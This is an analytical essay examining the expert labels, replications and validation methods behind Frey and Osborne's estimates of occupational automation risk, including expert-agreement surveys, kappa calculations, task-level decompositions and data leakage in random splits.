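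Osborne and Frey attribute the 9 percent to Arntz and colleagues' use of workers' personal traits as inputs, including sex, age, education and income. In such a model, they write, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This is a good objection, because a self-driving car works equally well whichever driver it replaces. They suggest that the OECD may have found a larger share of jobs at risk because it left out such traits. But the OECD average covers other countries and comes from a model with a different target. For the United States alone, Temizel's version of the OECD method gives 10 percent, so the traits probably account for little of the gap between 9 and 47 percent.

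They also argue that the OECD's model is less accurate, because it had a lower AUC when predicting held-out labels. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Frey and Osborne predicted an occupation's label from O*NET ratings, which average many people's answers, while Nedelkoska and Quintini had to predict it from one worker's answers. Everyone in an occupation has the same label, so if workers' tasks vary, a model that responds to the variation will predict the labels less well. The lower AUC could therefore mean that Nedelkoska and Quintini are right about the variation, or that their model is worse.

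Coelli and Borland blame the PIAAC data, which sort US workers into only 39 occupation groups and cover a limited set of tasks. They note that a model trained on these data cannot separate high-risk from low-risk occupations in the same group. If a group contains two occupations of equal size, with scores of 0.95 and 0.35, a model that can't tell them apart will give every worker 0.65. The average risk stays the same, but the share of workers above 0.7 falls from half to zero.

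The limited set of survey questions explains the low estimates better than the coarse occupation groups do. If the groups were the main problem, finer data should have brought the estimate back toward 47 percent, but Nedelkoska and Quintini, who used finer codes, and Pouliakas, who used people's own job descriptions, both arrived at 14 percent. In a logistic regression with a constant term, the predicted probabilities for the training data always average to the mean label. In Pouliakas's training sample, 55 percent of workers had a label of 1, so their predicted probabilities had to average 0.55 whatever questions were in the survey. When the answers are only weakly related to the labels, the predictions stay close to that average and few of them reach 0.7.

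This implies that more detailed questions should move people out of the middle. When Pouliakas entered the skills separately instead of combining them into summary scores, the share of people above 0.7 rose from 14 to about 20 percent, and the share below 0.3 rose from 12 to 14 percent. Some of the increase could come from fitting quirks in the data, but both shares rose, as expected.

Stephany and Lorenz, who surveyed the Austrian specialists, attribute the disagreement to the choice of model. If they are right, changing the model while keeping the same labels and ratings should close much of the gap. Coelli and Borland made this change, using a plain logistic regression, and the high-risk share rose from 48 to 54 percent. So the low estimates do not come merely from replacing a Gaussian process with a simpler model. But other modeling choices can matter a great deal. Perkio's Gaussian process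 classifier used the same nine ratings as Frey and Osborne's and gave probabilities much closer to 0.5.

The cut-off exaggerates the disagreement. The table uses Coelli and Borland's recalculation for the original classifier.

| Model | Above 0.7 | Between 0.5 and 0.7 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, United States | 48% | 16% | 64% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 32 countries | 14% | 32% | 46% |
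| Pouliakas, EU | 14% | 40% | 54% |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the original estimate is more than three times as high as the other two. At 0.5, the gap is only 10 to 18 percentage points, and some of that may be because the countries differ. The survey models give many more jobs a probability near the middle of the range, where the prediction is uncertain, so those jobs are not necessarily safe. The cut-off applies to the predicted probability of automation, not to a share of tasks, although Pouliakas describes the high-risk jobs in earlier studies as those in which at least 70 percent of the tasks are automatable.

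The 14 percent is therefore weak evidence that few jobs can be automated, because a less informative survey would have given an even lower figure. That doesn't make 47 percent right, though Osborne and Frey say it is not extraordinarily high, since over 40 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and under 2 percent do now. Their comparison shows that a large share of work can disappear over a century, but not that the Oxford classifier's predictions were justified in being so much more certain than those of the survey models.

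### Recent uses

Researchers were still using the labels and probabilities in 2025 and 2026. In one chapter of the doctoral thesis *Granular AI Risk Modelling from Tasks to Occupations And Workforce Implications* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025), Xu trains a graph neural network on hand labels from Frey and Osborne and from a 2018 study by Vermeulen and colleagues. Xu removed some occupations to balance the classes and avoid close neighbors, which left 112, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0. An earlier version of this work appeared at a conference in 2022.

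Xu's graph has 13,222 links between 910 occupations and the 135 skills they require. Each occupation starts with a list of numbers that summarizes the text of its O*NET tasks. The network then combines each occupation's numbers with those of its skills, and each skill's numbers with those of its occupations. This lets information from a labeled occupation reach an unlabeled one that needs the same skills. Frey and Osborne's classifier also relied on similarity between occupations, but measured it with only nine ratings.

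The network predicted 90.9 percent of the test labels correctly, compared with 85.7 percent for the best of four standard models. Xu calls this significantly better, but a tenth of 112 occupations is only about 11, and 90.9 percent is ten out of 11. One more mistake would have put the network below the best standard model. The standard models' scores fit a test on 28 occupations, so they do not seem to have been tested on the same occupations as the network.

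The network's probabilities are also close together. Xu used a cut-off of 0.69 and classed 230 of the 910 occupations, or 25 percent, as at risk. With Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7, only file clerks, which had the highest probability at 0.7002, would have been at risk. Xu considers 25 percent reasonable because it lies between earlier estimates of 9 and about 50 percent, but the share changes so much when the cut-off moves by 0.01 that it cannot help to decide between those estimates.

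Xu acknowledges that the labels are scarce and inevitably subjective, and that they exist only for whole occupations, each of which combines several kinds of job. The experts judged the attributes of occupations and did not consider changes in supply and demand. Xu adds that O*NET is too static to keep up with changes in technology and the demand for skills. Elsewhere in the thesis, Xu uses newly collected labels for individual tasks.

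In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) give students and career advisers a comparison of seven measures of exposure. Frey and Osborne's predicted probabilities are the oldest of these. The others draw on sources such as AI patents, ratings of tasks by people and language models, and records of what people ask chatbots to do. Steele and Cruz point out that only Frey and Osborne's measure treats a job as a single unit instead of a collection of tasks, activities or abilities. They also note that it resembles models of earlier waves of automation and predates the creative abilities of language models.

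Comparing the scores with newer measures is safer than training on them, because readers can see where they differ. But a comparison can still change how the scores are understood. Steele and Cruz write that a score can be interpreted as the probability that AI can fully automate a job, whereas the Oxford group had asked about computer-controlled equipment of any kind, including robots. A high Oxford score for a packing job and a high score for office work on a chatbot-based measure therefore refer to different technologies, and a student who compares them could mistake that difference for a disagreement about AI.

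Steele and Cruz also compare Frey and Osborne's assumptions with how people use AI. They analyze 1.9 million queries to Anthropic's Claude from one week in August 2025, along with published figures on the use of ChatGPT at work. People often used Claude for teaching and advising, which challenges the idea that only humans can do such work. They rarely used either system for negotiating or for caring for others, as the bottlenecks would predict. This is only indirect evidence about the labels, because in much of the teaching and advising Claude was helping a person with the work, while the Oxford group had asked whether a machine could do the whole job.

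## Would other experts give the same labels?

Frey and Osborne did not report asking a second group to repeat their labeling, but two later surveys help show what other experts would have said. One used the same 70 occupations, and the other asked Austrian experts about a different list.

### Walsh's survey of the same 70 occupations

In January and February 2017, Walsh asked AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts whether each of the 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The AI experts were authors from two selective AI conferences. The robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference and senior members of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Walsh kept sending them questionnaires until at least 100 had replied. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. They found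 the survey through an article about a poker program that had beaten top players.

The questionnaire showed ten occupations at a time, each with a link to a description of the work. It began with the five that Frey and Osborne's classifier ranked most automatable and the five it ranked least automatable, then worked toward the middle of the ranking. Walsh hoped easy questions at the start would keep people from giving up.

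| Group | People | Mean number marked at risk | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 |

The difference between the two groups of experts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096). Both groups marked clearly fewer occupations than the non-experts did, and fewer than the 37 that the Oxford group labeled 1. A robotics expert who marked 29 must have rejected at least eight of those 37.

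The experts also differed a great deal from one another. With a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the robotics experts would have marked between 19 and 39 occupations. If they had disagreed only about particular occupations, with no general tendency to say yes or no, the standard deviation could not have been much more than 4, because

√(70 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

So some experts must have been more inclined than others to say yes, whatever the occupation. Their expectations about AI probably explain part of this. Walsh also asked when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents who gave later dates tended to say yes to fewer occupations. The median date for a 50 percent chance of computers reaching that level was 2065 among robotics experts, 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts.

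With so much variation, a small group's labels can depend heavily on who is in it. Suppose the Oxford group consisted of five people like Walsh's AI experts, and it gave a 1 to as many occupations as its members would have marked on average. About one in nine such groups would have given a 1 to 37 or more occupations. The real group's size is unknown, but its higher count could be partly due to chance in who took part.

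### What the counts leave out

Walsh mainly reports how many occupations people marked, which is weak evidence of whether they marked the same ones. If two panels each marked 37 of the 70 occupations, they could have as few as four marked occupations in common (37 + 37 − 70 = 4).

The non-experts' median of 37 equals the Oxford total, but they cannot all have chosen the same occupations as the Oxford group. In the 2018 journal version of the study, Walsh gives percentages for the four occupations on which experts and non-experts differed most.

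| Occupation | Experts who marked it at risk | Non-experts who marked it at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% |

More than a third of the non-experts disagreed with the Oxford group's label of 0 for economists, and nearly half disagreed with its label of 1 for technical writers. Disagreements in opposite directions like these can cancel out in the total.

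Technical writers are also the clearest case of a label that other experts rejected. The Oxford group labeled the job automatable and was among the most confident about that label, but only 31 percent of Walsh's experts thought the job was likely to be automated within two decades. The experts' answers about economists, however, strongly support the Oxford label. Walsh picked these four occupations for a different reason, so they can't show how often his experts agreed with the Oxford group overall.

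An average of individual counts can also differ from the count a group would agree on. If 40 percent of experts marked every occupation and the rest marked none, the average count would be 28, but a majority vote would mark nothing. Nobody knows how the Oxford group combined its members' opinions, so it is unclear which figure from Walsh's survey should be compared with 37.

Walsh also asked about the next two decades, whereas the Oxford question had no time horizon. Allowing for twenty years of further progress should have led experts to label more occupations 1, which makes their lower counts more surprising. But people who hear "at risk of automation" may also consider whether employers will want the machines, which would have lowered the counts. Walsh does not report giving respondents the all-tasks rule or the condition about big data, either of which could have changed their answers.

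The non-experts may also have marked many occupations as automatable partly because the article that led them to the survey described an AI victory and then introduced Frey and Osborne's report. Their answers do not represent public opinion, because they chose to take part and were unusually educated (85 percent had a degree).

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to measure whether two panels give the same labels is to calculate the percentage of occupations on which they agree. But two panels that label at random will also agree fairly often, so researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

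Suppose that two panels each give a 1 to 37 of the 70 occupations, and that 30 of these are the same.

| | Panel B: 1 | Panel B: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: 1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Panel A: 0 | 7 | 26 | 33 |
| Total | 37 | 33 | 70 |

The panels agree on 30 ones and 26 zeros, which is 56 of 70, or 80 percent. If they had placed their 37 ones at random, the chance that both would give an occupation a 1 is 37/70 × 37/70, and the chance that both would give it a 0 is 33/70 × 33/70. These add up to about 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

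κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If only four occupations got a 1 from both panels, kappa would be about −0.89.

There is no fixed standard for a good kappa. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports values of 0.45 to 0.64 between experts who rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution, and calls this moderate. By that standard, the panels' kappa of 0.60 is respectable for a matter of judgment, but they still disagreed on 14 of the 70 occupations. The agreement between Blinder and his second scorer on which jobs could move abroad works out to a kappa of about 0.45.

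*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on automation itself. In the study, 52 AI experts rated how far current AI agents could automate 844 computer-based tasks, with at least two experts rating each task on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.539 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The Oxford group had to judge whole occupations rather than single tasks, and to imagine how employers might simplify the work rather than assess existing software, so its labels are probably not much easier to replicate.

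Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checking annotations agreed about 93 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they judged almost everything correct, and chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. This would not be a serious problem for the Oxford labels, which are almost evenly split between ones and zeros.

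High agreement, like a high AUC, would not show that the labels were true. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), for example, researchers checked an index of occupations' exposure to AI by asking other language models to choose between the index's labels and those of an earlier benchmark. They warn that the models' agreement may only show which labels a 2026 model gives when it follows the same instructions, and they recommend using annotators with experience in the occupations.

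### What Austrian experts said

The survey by Stephany and Lorenz included some people who knew the industries. Of its 35 respondents, 21 were academics and other specialists in machine learning and AI, and 14 represented Austrian companies. *Back to the Future* (Lorenz and Stephany, 2018) lists the companies' fields as construction, consulting, insurance, investment, media, real estate and retail. The researchers presented the project at data science meetups in Vienna, let participants pass the survey on to colleagues, and approached leading companies directly. The sample is small, and this recruitment made it far from random.

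The experts could skip any of the 100 occupations. For the rest, they judged whether technology would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks within ten years. This standard required less automation than the Oxford rule, but it had a strict deadline and was about what would happen, not what was possible.

Some occupations have close counterparts on both lists.

| Oxford occupation | Oxford label | Closest Austrian occupation | Austrian experts who said yes |
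|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 1 | Cashiers and ticket clerks | 90% |
| Taxi drivers | 1 | Car, taxi and van drivers | 76% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | Accountants | 63% |
| Market research analysts | 1 | Advertising and marketing professionals | 41% |
| Dishwashers | 1 | Kitchen helpers | 38% |
| Transportation, storage and distribution managers | 0 | Supply, distribution and related managers | 41% |
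| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | Cleaners and helpers in offices and hotels | 36% |
| Economists | 0 | Economists | 35% |
| Lawyers | 0 | Lawyers | 30% |
| Plumbers | 0 | Plumbers and pipe fitters | 18% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | Waiters | 18% |
| Hairdressers | 0 | Hairdressers | 7% |
| Childcare workers | 0 | Childcare workers | 3% |

The Austrian majority agrees with the Oxford label for 11 of these 13 occupations, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. This figure is rough because the 13 are a small selection and some of the matches are loose. Kitchen helpers, for instance, do more than wash dishes. In both disagreements, the Oxford group labeled the occupation 1 and the Austrian majority did not, which is consistent with Walsh's counts.

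The Austrian experts often disagreed with each other. At least 75 percent gave the same answer for only 45 of the 100 occupations (29 no, 16 yes). Accountants, lawyers and economists did not reach that level, although the Oxford group was confident about all three. With so few respondents, one answer can also decide whether an occupation reaches 75 percent agreement. About 22 of 29 experts said yes for taxi drivers, and one fewer yes would have put the occupation below the threshold.

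In these results, the number of occupations labelled automatable also depends on whether researchers average individual answers or take a majority vote. By the published percentages, the average expert said yes to about 43 occupations, but a majority said yes to only 37. If Walsh's experts followed the same pattern, a majority vote would have labelled fewer occupations automatable than their averages of 29 and 31.

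### Do technologists overrate technology?

Coelli and Borland suspect that the labelers knew too little about the jobs and overrated their own technology. The Austrian results give some support to their doubts about the label for accountants, since over a third of the experts answered no for that job, even though a yes required only that a significant part of the tasks could be automated. But neither survey can show whether Coelli and Borland are right, because neither collected labels from people who do the jobs.

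Lorenz and Stephany make a related argument for consulting local industry experts. They say machine-learning specialists understand the technology but may not know the social environment in which companies would use it. For example, some bank customers will prefer to talk to a person even when a chatbot is good enough. This is a good reason to include industry experts when forecasting adoption, but a weak objection to the Oxford labels, which were meant to record only what machines could do.

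To support their claim about bias, Coelli and Borland cite the research on surgeons and a suggestion by behavioral scientists that training in deterministic sciences, such as physics and chemistry, can make people worse at forecasting. Causes in those sciences have predictable effects, whereas psychologists and economists are used to outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly. The argument does not fit machine learning very well, because the field is largely about making predictions under uncertainty. Frey and Osborne's own classifier, for instance, produces probabilities.

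Walsh's results are more direct evidence, and they suggest that working on AI or robotics doesn't make people overrate it. On average, his experts marked five to eight fewer occupations as automatable than the non-experts did, and they expected human-level AI more than two decades later. This doesn't prove that the experts were unbiased, since both groups could have been too optimistic or too cautious. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technologists are generally more enthusiastic than everyone else.

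Some kinds of technologist may still be biased. Stephany and Lorenz found that their academics were slightly more inclined than the company representatives to say that technology would take over tasks. Walsh also describes an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the largest group of respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. They were much more likely than others to complete the survey and typically predicted human-level AI sooner. A workshop on machines and employment might similarly attract researchers who already expect large effects. That could explain why the Oxford group labelled more occupations as automatable than Walsh's experts did, but nobody has tested this.

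Workers have knowledge that technologists lack, but they may have biases of their own. Shao and colleagues also asked 1,500 workers how much human involvement their tasks needed. Workers and AI experts chose the same level on a five-point scale for only 26.9 percent of tasks. For 47.5 percent, workers chose more human involvement than the experts did. The workers may have known about difficulties that the experts overlooked, or they may have been describing how they would like to work. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as preferences and acknowledge that some workers may have worried about their jobs.

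### How well Frey and Osborne's defense holds up

The two surveys are also relevant to Frey and Osborne's defense of their method. Frey and Osborne argued that they labeled few occupations, chose cases they were confident about, and relied on the O*NET ratings to correct mistakes.

Labeling fewer occupations leaves less room for careless errors, but it makes each label more important. On average, each of the 70 labels helps determine the scores of nine other occupations. Labeling fewer occupations also would not help if the group was generally too ready to say that an occupation could be automated. Individual experts in Walsh's survey seem to have differed in how readily they said this.

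The group probably did improve agreement with other experts by labeling only the occupations it was confident about. Hardly any Austrian expert would dispute the zeros for childcare workers and hairdressers, and few would dispute the 1 for cashiers. But the group could judge only its own confidence, and other experts were divided over the label for accountants and mostly disagreed with the one for technical writers.

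Training only on occupations that experts agree about also affects the results. Stephany and Lorenz varied the agreement required to include an occupation in their training data. When they required a 50 percent majority, their logistic regression put 24 percent of Austrian workers at high risk. The figure rose to 45 percent when they required 75 percent agreement, and to 57 percent when they required 90 percent. Stricter thresholds made the labels more reliable as records of expert opinion, but they also made the model's predictions for the remaining occupations more confident.

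The O*NET ratings did not bring the classifier's scores closer to wider expert opinion for technical writers or economists. The classifier gave technical writers a probability of 0.89, close to the label of 1 that most of Walsh's experts rejected. It gave economists 0.43, although the Oxford group had labeled them 0 and 88 percent of Walsh's experts agreed. These are only two occupations, and the experts may be wrong about them.

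Frey and Osborne also cited their half-split test as evidence that their findings were robust to the choice of the 70 occupations, but the same group had labeled the occupations in every split. A direct test of subjectivity would be to train the classifier on another panel's labels for the same 70 occupations and compare the resulting scores. Walsh collected the answers needed for this test, but his articles give only the totals and a few percentages.

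## When similar occupations get different answers

Even if another panel supplied the labels, 632 of the 702 occupations would still have none. The classifier scores these occupations on the assumption, built into its covariance function, that occupations with similar ratings have similar labels. Its results therefore depend on which similarities between occupations the nine ratings capture.

Hairdressers and barbers do much the same work, but the classifier gave hairdressers a probability of 0.11 and barbers 0.80. Frey and Osborne's group had labeled hairdressers 0 and had not labeled barbers, whose nine ratings were evidently closer to those of jobs labeled 1. Similarly, travel guides have a probability of 0.057, while tour guides and escorts have 0.91.

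### Related occupations with opposite labels

The experts themselves gave opposite labels to several closely related occupations.

| Labeled 0 | Predicted probability | Labeled 1 | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineers | 0.019 | Civil engineering technicians | 0.75 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.10 | Electrical and electronics drafters | 0.81 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | Paralegals | 0.94 |
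| Judges | 0.40 | Judicial law clerks | 0.41 |
| Chefs and head cooks | 0.10 | Fast food cooks | 0.81 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0.94 | Dishwashers | 0.77 |

Except for waiters and dishwashers, the 0 went to the occupation with more authority or training. The experts were supposed to decide by the tasks, and a junior job can also include something that machines can't do. Seniority may still be a reasonable guide, since senior jobs tend to involve more judgment and dealing with people.

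Civil engineers and civil engineering technicians share many kinds of task. The comparison below uses O*NET's current task lists, which may differ from those the experts read.

| Kind of work | Civil engineers | Civil engineering technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Loads, water flow and stress on materials | Dimensions and quantities of material |
| Drawing | Plan and design structures with design software | Draft detailed drawings and layouts |
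| Working on site | Direct construction, inspect progress, test soils | Inspect contractors' work, carry out field surveys, test materials |
| Costing | Estimate costs to see whether a project is feasible | Estimate costs and draw up budgets |
| Dealing with people | Advise managers, present public reports | Negotiate prices with contractors, respond to complaints from the public |

The 0 for engineers is easy to justify because no machine in 2013 could direct a construction site. The 1 for technicians fits their calculations and drawings, but not their inspections or negotiations. O*NET OnLine's *Civil Engineering Technologists and Technicians* lists two tasks that involve negotiating, while its entry for civil engineers lists none. Under the all-tasks rule, both occupations should be labelled 0.

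The classifier reproduced the experts' split, so the nine ratings do differ between the two occupations. But each rating describes an occupation as a whole. The ratings can show that engineers need more of some skill than technicians do, but not whether any of the technicians' tasks rules out a label of 1. For example, O*NET currently scores the importance of negotiation for technicians at 38 out of 100, and a reader can't tell from that score that one of their tasks is negotiating prices.

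The case for separating lawyers from paralegals is better. Frey and Osborne argued that software was already replacing paralegals in legal research, and that cheaper research would help lawyers, whose work still required creative and social intelligence. The nine ratings include persuasion and negotiation, so the classifier has information that helps tell the two occupations apart.

Still, research is only part of a paralegal's job. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* also lists preparing briefs and contracts, organizing exhibits for trial, and meeting clients to discuss their cases. Under a strict reading of the rule, the meetings alone would give paralegals a 0. The experts seem to have judged both pairs by the main part of the work.

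Frey and Osborne also presented the gap between lawyers and paralegals as a success for the model, calling its predictions "strikingly in line" with technological trends. But the experts had labeled both occupations, so its predictions for them largely reproduced the training labels. Barbers and tour guides are better tests of what the model learned because they were not labeled.

### Dividing an occupation's probability among its tasks

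To divide each occupation's probability among its tasks, Brandes and Wattenhofer compared occupations by their tasks instead of their ratings. O*NET records which tasks in different occupations are similar, and Brandes and Wattenhofer called two occupations related if they had similar tasks. The 735 occupations they used were related to about 33 others on average.

They first had to estimate how much of a job each task takes up. O*NET reports what percentage of respondents perform a task at each of the seven frequencies on its scale. If *f*₁ to *f*₇ are those percentages, written as fractions, a task's share of the job is

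share = *x*₁*f*₁ + *x*₂*f*₂ + … + *x*₇*f*₇

Each occupation has its own weights *x*. If *x*₇ is 0.1, for example, a task that everyone performs hourly or more makes up 10 percent of the job. Brandes and Wattenhofer required that more frequent tasks never get a lower weight and that the shares in each job add up to 1. Many sets of weights meet these conditions, so they chose the set that differed least between related occupations.

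They then gave each task a value *p* between 0 and 1 for how automatable it is. The values had to satisfy

sum of (share × *p*) ≈ the occupation's probability

to within 1 percent of that probability. Among all the values that met this condition, they chose those with the smallest total difference between related tasks:

minimize the sum of |*p* − *p*′| over all pairs of related tasks

Both steps are linear programs, which are optimization problems in which the quantity to minimize and all the conditions are linear. The second step involved 105,748 pairs of related tasks, and the values within a pair differed by 9.3 percentage points on average.

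Some pairs got opposite values. Brandes and Wattenhofer trace this to cases like computer programmers and developers of software applications, who have many related tasks but very different probabilities, 48 and 4 percent. Suppose that the related tasks take up 80 percent of the time in both jobs. Even if all of a programmer's other tasks were fully automatable, the related ones would have to average at least 0.35, because

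0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48

For developers, the related tasks could average at most 0.05, because 0.8 × 0.05 is already 0.04. No set of values makes such similar work equally automatable in both jobs, so either the tasks are less alike than they appear in O*NET or at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

None of the 70 labels belongs to a computing occupation, so the gap between programmers and developers comes entirely from how the classifier extended labels from other fields. *Being Automated or Not?* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) nearly closed the gap by using a graph network that connects occupations through shared skills, which gave programmers a risk of about 8 percent. But the network also ranked transportation engineers sixth among the occupations most at risk, although O*NET lists them as a specialty within civil engineering, which the Oxford experts had labeled 0.

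Nearly all of Brandes and Wattenhofer's task values were 0 or 1. They welcomed this because people who do the jobs can dispute clear answers more easily. But linear programs tend to have their best solutions at the limits set by their constraints, so the values would probably have gone to the extremes even if most tasks were partly automatable. A value of 1 is therefore weak evidence that a machine can do the whole task.

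### Leaving one occupation out

Brandes and Wattenhofer also used the method to look for errors in Frey and Osborne's probabilities. For each occupation, they solved the linear program without it and gave each of its tasks the average value of related tasks in other occupations. They then used the task shares to combine these averages into a new probability.

For more than half of the occupations, the new probability was within 20 percentage points of the original. Some of the others changed drastically.

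| Occupation | Original probability | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation and benefits managers | 96% | 9.1% |
| First-line supervisors of production workers | 1.6% | 83% |
| Chemists | 10% | 42% |
| Judges | 40% | 50% |

To account for the 96 percent, the original linear program gave a value of 1 to all but two of the 23 tasks of compensation and benefits managers, including exit interviews. Brandes and Wattenhofer compared the tasks with related ones by hand, concluded that they did not seem automatable in the next few decades, and preferred their own figure. They did not claim to know the true value, and they said their manual check might be biased because it used the same kind of comparison as the linear program.

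Other scores in Frey and Osborne's appendix also make the 96 percent for compensation and benefits managers look doubtful. Human resources managers have a probability of 0.0055, and training and development managers 0.0063. Specialists in compensation, benefits and job analysis have 0.47, so by these scores the managers in that field are far more likely to be automatable than the specialists. That would be surprising, but it shows only that the scores are hard to reconcile, not which of them is wrong.

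Production supervisors were the only occupation whose re-estimate was much higher than the original figure. Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the correct value lay between the two. They judged that keeping attendance records and monitoring gauges were clearly automatable, but that working out production requirements from charts and work orders was not. The re-estimate may be too high because some of the supervisors' tasks resemble those of machine operators, most of whom have high scores. A supervisor who watches a gauge is partly checking on the operator, which a comparison with the operator's own gauge-reading could miss.

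Supervisors' scores vary widely in the original results too. First-line supervisors of mechanics have a 0.003 probability of automation, while those of housekeeping and janitorial workers have a probability of 0.94. The maids and janitors they supervise have lower probabilities, 0.69 and 0.66.

Brandes and Wattenhofer recommended that experts on the occupation examine the chemists' result in depth. The small change for judges made them confident that the original probability was correct, but it shows only that the scores are consistent with one another. The re-estimate comes from the scores of related occupations, which the same classifier produced. The Oxford experts had also labeled judges 0, meaning not automatable, and neither 40 nor 50 percent clearly fits that label.

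The method is most useful for choosing which scores to check. A large discrepancy means that similarity in tasks and similarity in ratings lead to different answers, and somebody who knows the job has to find out why. Brandes and Wattenhofer say that their results can refine Frey and Osborne's but not replace them, because the linear program needs the original probabilities as its starting point.

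### Relatives on both sides of a random split

Similar occupations with the same label cause a different problem, which affects the held-out test. Machine-learning researchers call it leakage when a model gets information in training that helps it on the test but would not be available in real use. For example, taxi drivers, bus drivers and delivery drivers are all labeled 1. When Frey and Osborne randomly divided the 70 occupations in half, all three would have landed in the same half about 24 percent of the time. In the other splits, the classifier had to predict the label of at least one kind of driver after training on another.

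The labeled set contains many such related occupations. The table groups the 70 occupations, which Coelli and Borland also list, into families by the first two digits of their occupational codes, and shows the families with at least four labels.

| Occupational family | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and financial operations | 9 | 2 |
| Office and administrative support | 7 | 0 |
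| Transportation and material moving | 6 | 1 |
| Architecture and engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Legal | 2 | 2 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2 | 2 |
| Personal care and service | 1 | 3 |
| Management | 0 | 4 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0 | 4 |

An occupation's family alone is a fairly good guide to its label. Guessing each label from the majority of the other labels in the family, without looking at any ratings, is right for 42 of the 63 occupations that have such a majority, or two-thirds. Fourteen of the 21 mistakes are in engineering, law and food service, the families that contain the contrasting pairs.

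This also means that 70 labels provide less information than 70 independent ones would. A second kind of driver adds little to what the first has already shown. Survey statisticians correct for such overlap with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of labels, *m* is the size of the family that the average labeled occupation belongs to, and *r* is the correlation between labels in the same family. For the 70 labels, *m* is about 5.4 and *r* is about 0.4, so the effective number of labels is about 25. The formula is for estimating an average, such as the share of occupations labeled 1. The reduction is probably smaller for a classifier, because the ratings already account for some of the similarity within families. The AUC range calculated earlier, 0.82 to 0.97, is still too narrow because the calculation assumed the labels were independent.

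It is unclear how much leakage inflated the AUC. Frey and Osborne's classifier used only the nine ratings, not job titles or families, so a related occupation in the training half helped only if its ratings were similar. A random split is also a fair test for unlabeled occupations that are closely related to labeled ones. For instance, when the classifier scored school bus drivers, its training data included the label for transit bus drivers.

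It is a poor test for occupations with no similar labeled occupations. Three occupational families have no labels: computing and mathematics, protective services such as policing, and installation, maintenance and repair. The classifier had to score all the occupations in these families using labels from other fields, which is harder than predicting one kind of driver from another.

The same limitation affects Frey and Osborne's claim that their findings were robust to the choice of the 70 occupations. A random half of the 70 nearly always includes some drivers, some clerks and some health professionals. The splits therefore show how the classifier performs when individual occupations are missing from its training data, but provide little evidence about how it would perform if a whole kind of work were missing.

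### Holding out whole families

In a stricter test, researchers would train the classifier on all but one family of occupations, predict the labels of the family left out, and repeat this for each family. They would then calculate a single AUC from all 70 predictions, because AUC is undefined for a family whose labels are all ones or all zeros. If the AUC stayed near 0.89, the relation between ratings and labels would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work. A large drop would suggest that the classifier had relied on similar occupations in the training data.

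Some of the drop could occur because removing the office family takes away seven ones and no zeros, which would lower the classifier's predictions for clerks whatever their ratings. Researchers could control for this by comparing the result with tests that remove seven ones drawn from across all the families.

Official families also don't always group similar occupations together. Couriers are in the office family, although they have more in common with delivery drivers than with file clerks. Researchers could instead group occupations by their task descriptions. In *occ2vec*, Mühlbach converted O*NET's descriptions, tasks and ratings into a list of 1,024 numbers for each of 873 occupations, so that similar occupations have similar lists. In his plots, occupations clustered by official family and by the education they require. Models trained on task text can therefore easily learn which occupations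 belong to the same family, and a random split may overstate their accuracy more than that of a model with nine ratings.

Xu and colleagues recognized part of the problem and removed some labeled occupations that were too close to each other, such as web developers and software programmers. They then split the remaining 112 at random. Removing close occupations should reduce leakage, but they don't explain how they measured closeness, and related occupations could still end up on both sides of the split. It can also discard contrasting pairs, such as lawyers and paralegals, which best show whether a model can tell similar jobs apart.

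Nobody appears to have published a test that holds out whole families from the 70 labels. A related study shows why the results could vary by family. *Estimating Government Worker Skills* (2026) tested its estimates of workers' skills by dividing the data by occupational group. The correlation with the full-sample estimates was 0.77 for sales workers and 0.55 for health workers. It was very low for school principals and for the military and police, which the study attributes to small training samples. The Oxford families would have the same problem, since the largest contains only 11 labels.

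The 70 labels allow a simple version of the test. Researchers could remove both members of a contrasting pair, such as civil engineers and civil engineering technicians, from the training data, along with the rest of their family, and see which member the classifier scores higher. The published probabilities put five of the six pairs in the experts' order (though judges and law clerks differ by only 0.01), but the classifier had trained on all twelve labels.

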